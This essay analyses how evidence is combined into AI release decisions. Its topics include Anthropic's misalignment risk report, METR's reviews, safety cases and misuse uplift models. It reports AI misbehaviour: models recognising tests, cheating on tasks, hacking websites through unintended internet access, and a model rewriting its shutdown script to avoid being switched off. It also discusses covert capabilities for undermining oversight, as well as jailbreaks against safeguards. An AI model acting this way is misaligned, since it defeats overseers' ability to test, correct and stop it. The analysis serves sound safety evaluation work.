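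When the dependence is more complicated, analysts can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. Littlewood and David Wright built one for a two-legged argument in 2007. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt by two-thirds. They also found cases in which adding an entirely favourable second leg lowered confidence in the claim.

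A small network for AI tests shows how that can happen. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of getting through a test with nothing flagged, and an acceptable model has a 50% chance. All the tests use the same grader, which has a 10% chance of being broken, and a broken grader never flags anything. The ratios below again divide the probability for an unsafe model by the probability for an acceptable one, so a lower ratio is stronger evidence that the model is acceptable.

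| Tests with nothing flagged | Ratio if the grader certainly works | Ratio allowing for a broken grader | Probability that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.78 | 44% |

The third clean result lowers the probability that the model is acceptable. A working grader would usually have flagged something by then, even in an acceptable model, so a perfect record is mostly evidence that the grader is broken. After five clean tests, the probability of a broken grader rises from 10% to 88%. An evaluator who multiplied the likelihood ratios and assumed the grader worked would be almost sure that the model was fine.

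### Assurance 2.0 and its treatment of doubts

Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how far to trust them. Barrett and colleagues applied it to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability to help attackers. (The strongest models of late 2026 could hardly use such an argument, given GPT-6 Astra's success against the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network.)

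In Assurance 2.0, the developer first builds the positive argument, then searches for doubts and tries to resolve them, and finally judges whether the remaining doubts are tolerable.

In the first stage, the developer writes down every assumption that a step needs. Barrett and colleagues give a hypothetical fragment of a safety case in which the developer claims that it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support this, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. The argument also needs a side-claim, which is the assumption that these three activities follow one another without delay. Writing down the side-claim lets a reviewer question whether it is realistic.

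The second stage is about defeaters, the method's name for doubts that could overturn part of the argument. There are three kinds, which the chat-only release can illustrate:

- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a fifth chat test on which the new model does much worse.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, for example because the four chat tests share most of their prompts.
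- An *undercutting* defeater leaves the evidence alone but breaks its link to the claim. If the new model recognised the chat tests and behaved better because of it, the scores could be accurate and still show little about ordinary use.

People are bad at finding defeaters for their own arguments, so Barrett and colleagues recommend including outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. In the seven-day example, the developer's evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful drill. A challenger might produce evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure, which would undercut the evidence from the drill.

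Evidence never proves a claim about the world with certainty, so Assurance 2.0 sets a threshold for the weight of evidence above which the analyst treats a narrow claim as true. It measures weight by how much the evidence changed the analyst's belief, because the final probability may have been high before the evidence was considered. For example, an evaluator who was 90% sure before a test and 92% sure after it has learned very little from the test.

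The threshold makes an argument easier to check, but it hides the small doubt left at each step. With a threshold of 95%, all eight steps of the earlier chain would pass and the conclusion would count as established, although the probability that every step holds may be only 66%. The third stage has to detect this, which is one reason to attach numbers to the argument.

### Numbers on arguments, for and against

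Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of calculating confidence in an argument from confidence in its components. The "product" method multiplies the confidence in each component, which assumes the components are independent. The "sum of doubts" method subtracts the total doubt from 100%, which gives the lowest confidence the whole argument could have, however the doubts are related. For a fragment of a cyber safety case with only seven components, both methods required 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% for the whole. With 50 components, the requirement would be 99.9%.

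They doubt that anyone could justify such numbers, particularly for claims about future events. They also point out that every component in their fragment had to hold. Parallel lines of support could do better if they were diverse enough.

The numbers for individual claims have to come from somebody's judgment, which a Delphi panel is one way to collect. Experts give their estimates and reasons separately, read an anonymous summary of what the others wrote, and revise over several rounds. This stops the most senior or talkative person from dominating. Barrett and colleagues replaced the human experts with language models, so that an outsider can rerun the panel and read its reasoning. They propose the method as worth further study.

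A repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them could be little more informative than one model's estimate. A panel of models is also a poor choice if its members are closely related to the model under assessment. The panel would be more convincing if someone had tested it on many past forecasts of the same kind, but catastrophic cyberattacks with AI have no such history.

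Many safety engineers object to expressing confidence as a number. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that advocates of methods for quantifying confidence usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them against experience, and that some of the methods can give implausible results. They also cite a study that interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods, five had no clear view, and one had a positive view, having used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

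Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these problems because it applies numbers only to arguments that have passed a logical check, and because its calculations are conservative. This answers part of the objection, but a conservative calculation cannot correct estimates that were too high, and the logical check does not show how good the estimates are. They themselves say that the final figure means little on its own and should be used only for comparisons, such as between two versions of an argument.

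This more modest use is easy to defend. In the chat-only example, nobody should release a model because a calculation gave 75%, but the calculation does show that making the prompts more representative deserves more work than adding trials. An argument that needs eight steps to hold, each described only as "likely", is weak even if nobody assigns probabilities to the steps and multiplies them.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, so reviewers should not start by auditing them. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses and look for inventive ways to test them. This criticism is fair for claims such as "risk is low". But splitting a claim into parts can show which experiment is missing, and Barrett and colleagues found that trying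 to quantify their argument helped improve it, even though they did not trust the total.

### How Anthropic divides the risk of misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an unusually detailed public example of a developer combining unlike evidence. It covers the company's models as of July 15, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that only staff use. Its misalignment section considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping the company's control.

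Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that its precautions fail to prevent. It divides the misalignment that arises naturally in training into three types and treats the risk from each as a product:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{j} P_j \times H_j \times U_j$$

*P* is the probability that the type exists in the models, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that precautions do not prevent. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only under particular conditions. Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

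| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Two more claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are enough to consider, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

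The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this breakdown an accounting identity, which is true by definition but hard to fill in. It is still useful because it shows which parts of the estimate depend on judgment. In the second row, for example, Anthropic does not rate the harm, which could be enormous, and precautions are only "somewhat likely" to prevent it. The low total therefore depends heavily on Claim 3, that this type of misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

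Mowshowitz also disputes Claim 6, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists undetected, Anthropic's detection methods have already failed and are unlikely to limit the damage. This is a good objection, since *U* has to describe the world in which the misalignment exists. Its effect on the total is moderate, though, because raising *U* from 40% to 90% would make the risk in that row 2.25 times as high. An error in Claim 3 could matter much more, because a probability that seems to be 2% may be 10% or 20%.

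### Four supports for one claim

Claim 3 has four supports, all weaker than the claim itself.

| Support | Kind of evidence | Anthropic's rating of unknown pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| 3.2 | Experiments that deliberately trained misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 | The training that produced the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
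| 3.4 | The alignment assessment of the current models | Unlikely |

Parallel lines of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone. Anthropic gives its ratings in words, but suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, each starting from a neutral 50%. The likelihood ratios are then 0.25 for the first and fourth supports and 0.54 for the other two. If all four supports are independent, the ratios multiply to 0.018, and the probability of severe pervasive misalignment falls to 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. If the supports all repeat one another, the probability is still 20%.

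What a support adds also depends on the starting probability. If someone thought the probability was 20% before seeing any evidence, a support that leaves it at 20% has added nothing, and one that leaves it at 35% has weakened the safety case. Readers could combine the supports more easily if Anthropic reported how far each one shifts the odds instead of the resulting probability.

The four supports share a premise, Claim 1, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that in tests the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

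Support 3.1 depends on Claim 1 because Anthropic's experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them. Support 3.4 depends on Claim 1 even more directly, since a model with strong covert capabilities could behave well throughout an alignment assessment.

The other two supports depend only partly on Claim 1. For support 3.2, Anthropic argues that models it deliberately trained to be misaligned were not subtle about it, and that ordinary training is unlikely to produce misalignment on that scale. The first point is about detection, but the second is about what training does, so it doesn't depend on Claim 1. (Anthropic is less confident in this support since failures at OpenAI led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.) Support 3.3 also concerns what training tends to produce, but Anthropic argues that misbehaviour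 in use would have appeared during training first, which is reassuring only if staff could have seen it.

Suppose an acceptable model would always produce these four kinds of reassuring evidence. If *c* is the probability that Claim 1 is true, *L* is the combined likelihood ratio of the four supports when it is true, and *L*₀ is their ratio when it is false, then

$$LR = c\,L + (1-c)\,L_0$$

If a false Claim 1 makes all four supports worthless, *L*₀ is 1. If supports 3.2 and 3.3 keep their full strength, *L*₀ is 0.54 × 0.54, or 0.29.

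| Probability that Claim 1 is true | Misalignment, if all four supports fail with Claim 1 | Misalignment, if 3.2 and 3.3 survive |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 18% | 6.8% |

Anthropic calls strong covert capabilities "unlikely". If that again means a 20% chance, the last row applies. If all four supports fail whenever Claim 1 fails, together they are hardly better than the best one alone, and adding a fifth that fails in the same way would not help.

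If "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 25%, the two results become 9% and 1.2%. The ratings may already allow for some doubt about Claim 1, but correcting for this changes little. The results depend most on whether the evidence about training holds without Claim 1. Starting from a probability below 50% would also lower them. Starting from 10%, even the worst result in the table falls to 2.3%, but much of that low figure then comes from the starting assumption, which needs its own justification.

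Claim 1 concerns only whether models can hide what they do, but Anthropic must also look for misbehavior and notice it. Mowshowitz points out that models in Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company discovered this only in a retrospective review after the events at OpenAI. The models needed no covert ability to go unnoticed until then. The incidents are weaker evidence about pervasive misalignment, which would by definition show up far more often than three times in 141,006. Mowshowitz thinks Claims 1 and 3 are probably true for the present models but doubts much of the evidence that Anthropic offers for them.

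The supports may share other weaknesses. If training rewards the behaviour that the alignment assessment measures, a good assessment becomes less informative. Anthropic addresses and largely dismisses this concern, but Claude raised it again in a review of the argument that Anthropic published in the same document. The review shows that an AI can find plausible defeaters. Claude's lack of objection to other points should add little confidence in them, since Claude belongs to the family of models under assessment.

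### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has described misalignment risk in similar words since its first report of this kind, though the scope and structure of its argument have changed.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
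| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice exercise published with one internal and one outside review. In April, Anthropic added that it would need to speed up its work on precautions to keep risks low.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low" because it had become less certain of the argument as a whole, even though it reasoned that the individual claims about natural misalignment implied a very low risk. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The two explanations are compatible. The incidents caused no catastrophe, but models did harmful things that Anthropic's methods had not caught at the time,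 which is a reason to trust those methods less.

An adjustment like this is sensible because the writer of a chain of claims can only account for the doubts they thought of, and recent surprises are evidence that there are others. But Anthropic does not show how large the adjustment should be, so a reader cannot tell why the incidents justified one step on the scale rather than two. When it published the report, Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real people. Those transcripts are directly relevant to Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

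Mowshowitz notes a simpler reason for the new rating. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The total risk includes that risk, so it cannot be rated below low, however good the argument about natural misalignment is.

Claim 7, that the eight pathways are sufficient, is harder to assess. Mowshowitz rejects it on the grounds that Anthropic built its defences with those eight in mind. The defences' success against the eight shows little about how they would perform against a ninth that nobody foresaw.

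### What METR's reviews found

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined an earlier version of the argument, from a draft about Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic shared on March 3. METR saw the unredacted text and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It agreed with the conclusion in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its view of the four main claims was more mixed.

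| Claim about Claude Opus 4.6 | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
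| 4. The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR found that the evidence for the third claim "does not convincingly add up". It thought the model could probably recognise many of the simulated scenarios as artificial. It also pointed to clearly misaligned behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that the assessment had missed. These cases were not severe, but they suggested that the assessment might have missed others.

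The second claim depends on the third, because finding no evidence of bad goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. Doubt about the third claim therefore makes the second less reassuring, even though METR agreed that the second was literally true. The conclusion could still hold without these two claims if the first and fourth were strong enough to support it, but METR had reservations about the fourth. Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities was a small survey of its own staff. METR did not expect such a survey to catch dangerous new abilities reliably, and it wanted more predictions about long tasks that a test could prove wrong.

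METR also wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities. This is stronger evidence against missed abilities than against hidden goals. Many people had been trying to get the most out of the model, and they would probably have revealed an ability that the staff survey missed. But a model with hidden goals might do nothing conspicuous for weeks. If only 30% of such models would have caused a visible incident by then, the absence of one has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and lowers a 10% probability of hidden goals only to about 7%.

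This evidence came only after the release, so METR's agreement in March does not show that Anthropic's argument would have been good enough in February. METR recommends reading its review of the original February 11 version, but METR also took the uneventful weeks into account in that review.

Private information changed METR's view on several points, not always in the same direction. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

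METR staff had much less information for their October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review of the August argument as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. With only the report, reviewers can check whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but they are less likely to learn of problems like the faulty experiments that Anthropic disclosed to METR during the earlier review. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that its feedback led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions.

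METR had wider access when it examined a different section of the August report, on the danger that AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data and agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the time before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic believed they had not crossed it. METR had been more critical of the February version of the section, judging in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

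In March and November, METR agreed that the risk was low, but a reader who saw only those conclusions would miss its doubts about a central claim and a threshold. Cotra argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can assess the risk themselves and judge the quality of the evaluators' work.

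## From combined evidence to a release decision

Whether to release a model depends on what each possible mistake would cost as well as on how likely the model is to be unsafe. A developer can release an unsafe model, or it can needlessly hold back an acceptable one. The loss ratio, *L*, is the cost of the first mistake divided by the cost of the second. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

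$$P(\text{unsafe}) \times C_{\text{unsafe release}} \;\le\; P(\text{acceptable}) \times C_{\text{needless delay}}$$

Rearranging this gives the rule that Kaur derives, which is to release only if

$$\text{posterior odds of unsafe} \le \frac{1}{L}$$

If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay (a loss ratio, *L*, of 100), release is justified only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%. These posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the combined evidence, so that ratio must be at most 1/(*L* × prior odds). The limit is 0.01 for someone who starts from even odds and 0.1 for someone who starts from 1 to 10. For a harm that an unsafe model commits 0.1% of the time, the first person needs 9,204 clean prompts and the second needs 4,602, by Kaur's figures. A favourable prior can therefore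 halve the testing a developer has to do, which is a good reason to fix the prior before anyone sees the results.

### The decision for the invented assistant

For the eight invented tests, let "unsafe" mean that the new model has double its predecessor's odds of unsafe behaviour, and "acceptable" mean that the odds are unchanged. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10 and the loss ratio is 100. If the tests have an average log odds ratio of *y* with standard error *s*, the likelihood ratio is

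$$LR = \exp\left(\frac{2y\ln 2 - (\ln 2)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

| Tests | Average | Standard error | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds of unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent, ignoring overlap | 0.80 | 0.25 | 153 | 15 to 1 |
| Agent, errors correlated at 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 23 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Chat, errors correlated at 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00004 | 1 to 280,000 |

The model does not qualify for release for agent use. The odds that it is unsafe are 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%, and these odds are about 230 times the limit. Ignoring the overlap between the agent tests would have overstated the evidence nearly sevenfold, but the decision would have been the same.

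Release for chat alone passes easily if the tests are sound. But if they share a bias that makes the new model look safer by about 0.5 on the log odds scale, the likelihood ratio rises to 0.1, which leaves no margin. For an old model with a 10% rate of unsafe behaviour, a bias that large means the tests miss more than a third of the new model's unsafe answers and none of the old model's. This bias is larger than the 0.37 shift Nayan and colleagues produced by mentioning a grader, but close enough to it that a developer can't dismiss the possibility.

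The evaluator who earlier expected a bias of 0.2, give or take 0.3, gets a likelihood ratio of 0.099 for chat. This is just under the limit of 0.1, so the model barely passes. The result is slightly worse if the evaluator treats the doubt as a chain of conditions. The safety case for chat had about a 25% chance of failing. If a failed argument returns the evaluator to the prior, the probability that the model is unsafe is 25% of 9%, or 2.3%, which is above the limit for that probability. To meet that limit, the developer would need to be about 89% sure that the argument holds. Adding the two calculations together would largely count the same doubts twice, but both put the chat release close to the limit.

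The decision also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. If it means a 20% increase in the odds rather than a doubling, the chat tests have a likelihood ratio of 0.20, which would fail at a loss ratio of 100. But a 20% increase would do less harm than a doubling, so its loss ratio should be lower. An evaluator who changes the definition of "unsafe" has to reconsider the losses as well.

### Disagreement about the prior and the costs

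Ideally, the prior comes from a record of past releases. If two of the last 22 updates to an assistant had turned out much worse than the version they replaced, prior odds of 1 to 10 would be reasonable. Developers of the most capable models rarely have such a record for severe harms, so someone has to estimate the prior by judgment. The prior must also leave out the evidence under consideration. A manager who is confident in a model because of its good chat scores can't use that confidence as the prior and then multiply by the likelihood ratio of the same scores.

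The losses are harder to settle because different people bear them. A developer bears most of the loss from a delay, as lost revenue, while users and strangers bear much of the harm from an unsafe release. The developer's loss ratio may therefore be far lower than society's. Delay can also hurt the public, for instance by keeping a less safe predecessor in use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own limits.

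The table gives the highest loss ratio at which the rule would allow release, so people who disagree can check whether their disagreement affects the decision.

| Prior odds of unsafe | Agent use | Chat, if the tests are unbiased | Chat, allowing for bias of 0.2 ± 0.3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 100 | 4 | 2.8 million | 1,000 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.4 | 280,000 | 100 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.04 | 28,000 | 10 |

Arguing over whether to release the model for agent use is pointless, because even an optimist who puts the prior odds that it is unsafe at 1 to 100 could release it only if an unsafe release were at most about four times as bad as a needless delay. For chat use, the decision is worth arguing over only if people suspect that the tests are biased, in which case a tenfold change in either the prior odds or the loss ratio changes the decision. An evaluator should therefore publish the likelihood ratio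 separately from the prior and the loss ratio, so that a regulator or a customer can substitute other values.

If the parties still can't agree, it makes sense to give more weight to the people who would suffer the harm, especially if it is irreversible. But using the most pessimistic prior and the highest loss ratio anyone proposes goes too far, because one sufficiently pessimistic participant could then block every release.

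### From scores to expected harm

The rule treats a model as either unsafe or acceptable, but harm comes in degrees. For ordinary misbehaviour, a developer can estimate the total harm by multiplying the number of uses by the rate of unsafe acts and the average harm per act. Harm from deliberate misuse is harder to estimate because safeguards work partly by making attackers give up.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and several collaborators, presents a model for this case. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long each person spends getting past the safeguards. The developer doesn't ban red teamers' accounts during this test, since that would interrupt their search. Instead, it adds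 time to their totals based on a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.

The expected harm per year is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts at an attack per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after investing time *t*. Experts estimate most of these by judgment, with help from capability tests. The red-team result enters through *p*. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per day and needs extra time *E*(*r*) to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

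$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The attacker can make the same progress as before but takes longer, and some attackers run out of patience first. The uplift from releasing the assistant is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all. (The paper's printed formula for the second quantity uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

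Suppose safeguards triple the time an attacker needs. The numbers below are invented.

| Days an attacker will invest | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 90 | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 180 | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Average per attempt | | 0.08% | 1.22% | 0.16% |

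With ten attempts a year and $10 billion of damage per success, the unprotected assistant adds $1.14 billion of expected damage per year and the safeguarded one adds $80 million. A developer with a limit of $100 million could release the safeguarded one. If the experts had guessed twenty attempts, its expected damage would be $160 million, which exceeds the limit. The safeguards would remove an estimated 93% of the uplift in both cases, so the model is more reliable for comparing safeguards than for judging whether the total damage is acceptable.

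Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its six simplifying assumptions are false but can be made cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, so the estimate would be too low if a helpful assistant encouraged more people to try. But an estimate so cautious that it always predicts disaster would hold back safe models, and people would learn to ignore it.

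The model can also show how quickly a developer must respond if safeguards fail after release. In one simulation, the researchers made every safeguard fail at once, as if someone had published a jailbreak that works on any request. The risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to prepare, so a developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would stay below the limit. But this result depends on the simulation's example values, and a month would be far too slow for attacks that take only days.

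### Reporting certainty separately from the conclusion

An estimate of $80 million in expected harm could rest on careful measurements or on guesses. Medical guideline panels face the same difficulty, and many use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel states its best estimate of a treatment's effect, then separately rates its certainty in that estimate as high, moderate, low or very low.

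Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high certainty, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating for flaws in how researchers ran the studies, inconsistent results, imprecision, likely publication bias, and indirectness (the studies covered different patients or outcomes from the ones that matter). It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large. The panel separately judges how strongly to recommend a treatment, taking into account costs and patients' values. It may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the patients would otherwise probably die.

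An evaluator could rate the invented results in a similar way:

| Use | Conclusion | Certainty | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Somewhat safer than the predecessor | Low | Wide interval once overlap is included; the model may recognise the tests |
| Agent | About double the odds of a harmful step | Moderate | Four consistent results that survive plausible bias; simulated tools and few trials |

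Giving two models the same prompts is a controlled experiment, so the evidence that one does better on those prompts can start with a high certainty rating. Most of the doubt comes from indirectness, because the developer cares about real use rather than the test prompts. Certainty ratings still depend on judgment, but a reader who disagrees with one can point to the specific reason for it that they dispute. The evaluator must avoid counting a doubt twice. If the likelihood ratio already allows for a bias, the developer shouldn't also demand a wider margin because that bias lowered the certainty rating.

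A single word for risk can mix up the level of risk with how certain the assessment is. In August, Anthropic changed its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which reflected less trust in the argument as a whole. "Very low risk, with less certainty than before" would have been more informative.

### How developers turn results into ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each area, the framework describes two levels of capability in words, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development too. A group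 of senior staff reviews the evidence and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, can recommend release, more tests or stronger protections. The company's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI applied this process to its Astra model in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. It acted on that conclusion while testing continued. This fits the decision rule, because when the loss ratio is high, a developer should respond long before danger becomes more likely than not. But OpenAI doesn't state how improbable the Critical level would have to be before it would rule that level out, so outsiders can't tell what loss ratio it was using.

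The framework calls for halting further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. For Astra, which was rated "cannot rule out", OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new security requirements.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes four kinds of capability or use that call for stronger precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models in sensitive roles, and one concerns automated research. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must assess both the risk from every threat and the overall risk, and explain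 whether the benefits justify the overall risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model.

Earlier versions were stricter on paper. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they tied each capability level to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those in place in time. The company now argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if careless ones carried on. In the decision rule, this argument reduces the harm counted against an unsafe release, because rivals' models would cause some of that harm anyway. The argument can be correct for one company, but if every company makes it at the same time, the total risk rises and nobody is responsible for it. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its board and an independent trust to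 approve any decision that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals.

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which are the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm through the main routes the company can foresee. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the first level for weapons of mass destruction from version 3.0 of the company's framework. A model reaches this level if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is close to the uplift that Clymer and colleagues calculate, but DeepMind gives no number for the limit.

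Safety frameworks across the industry are similarly vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. The study predates Anthropic's rewritten policy, and it measured written commitments, which may be weaker or stronger than what companies do. However, an outsider needs a written limit to predict a release decision, and most frameworks don't contain one.

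Ziosi and colleagues identify two further gaps. Developers often leave no safety margin for weak elicitation or for safeguards that fail later. They also tend to judge each risk alone, with no agreed way to decide whether the total is acceptable. Some established industries allow a higher risk in one place if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. For the invented assistant, that would mean accepting more harmful steps by the agent in exchange for fewer bad answers in chat. The trade could be reasonable when the harms are similar and minor, but better chat answers don't compensate someone whose files the agent has deleted. A developer can set a limit for each severe risk and another for the total, and require the model to meet all of them.

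### What outside evaluations change

An evaluation's conclusion can depend on how the developer releases the model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) is an example. DeepSeek commissioned the work but had no right to review or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, with and without added guardrails. It found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the strongest open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas.

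The safeguard results were less reassuring. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would resist being switched off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown result because the model often recognised such tests.

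A company that offers the model through its own servers can use results from tests run with guardrails, but anyone deciding whether to publish the weights should use results from tests run without them. The one-month response in the misuse model depends on being able to restrict access later, which is no longer possible once the weights are published. Publishing the weights of a less capable model can therefore be riskier than offering a more capable one behind strong safeguards, as Concordia AI also argues.

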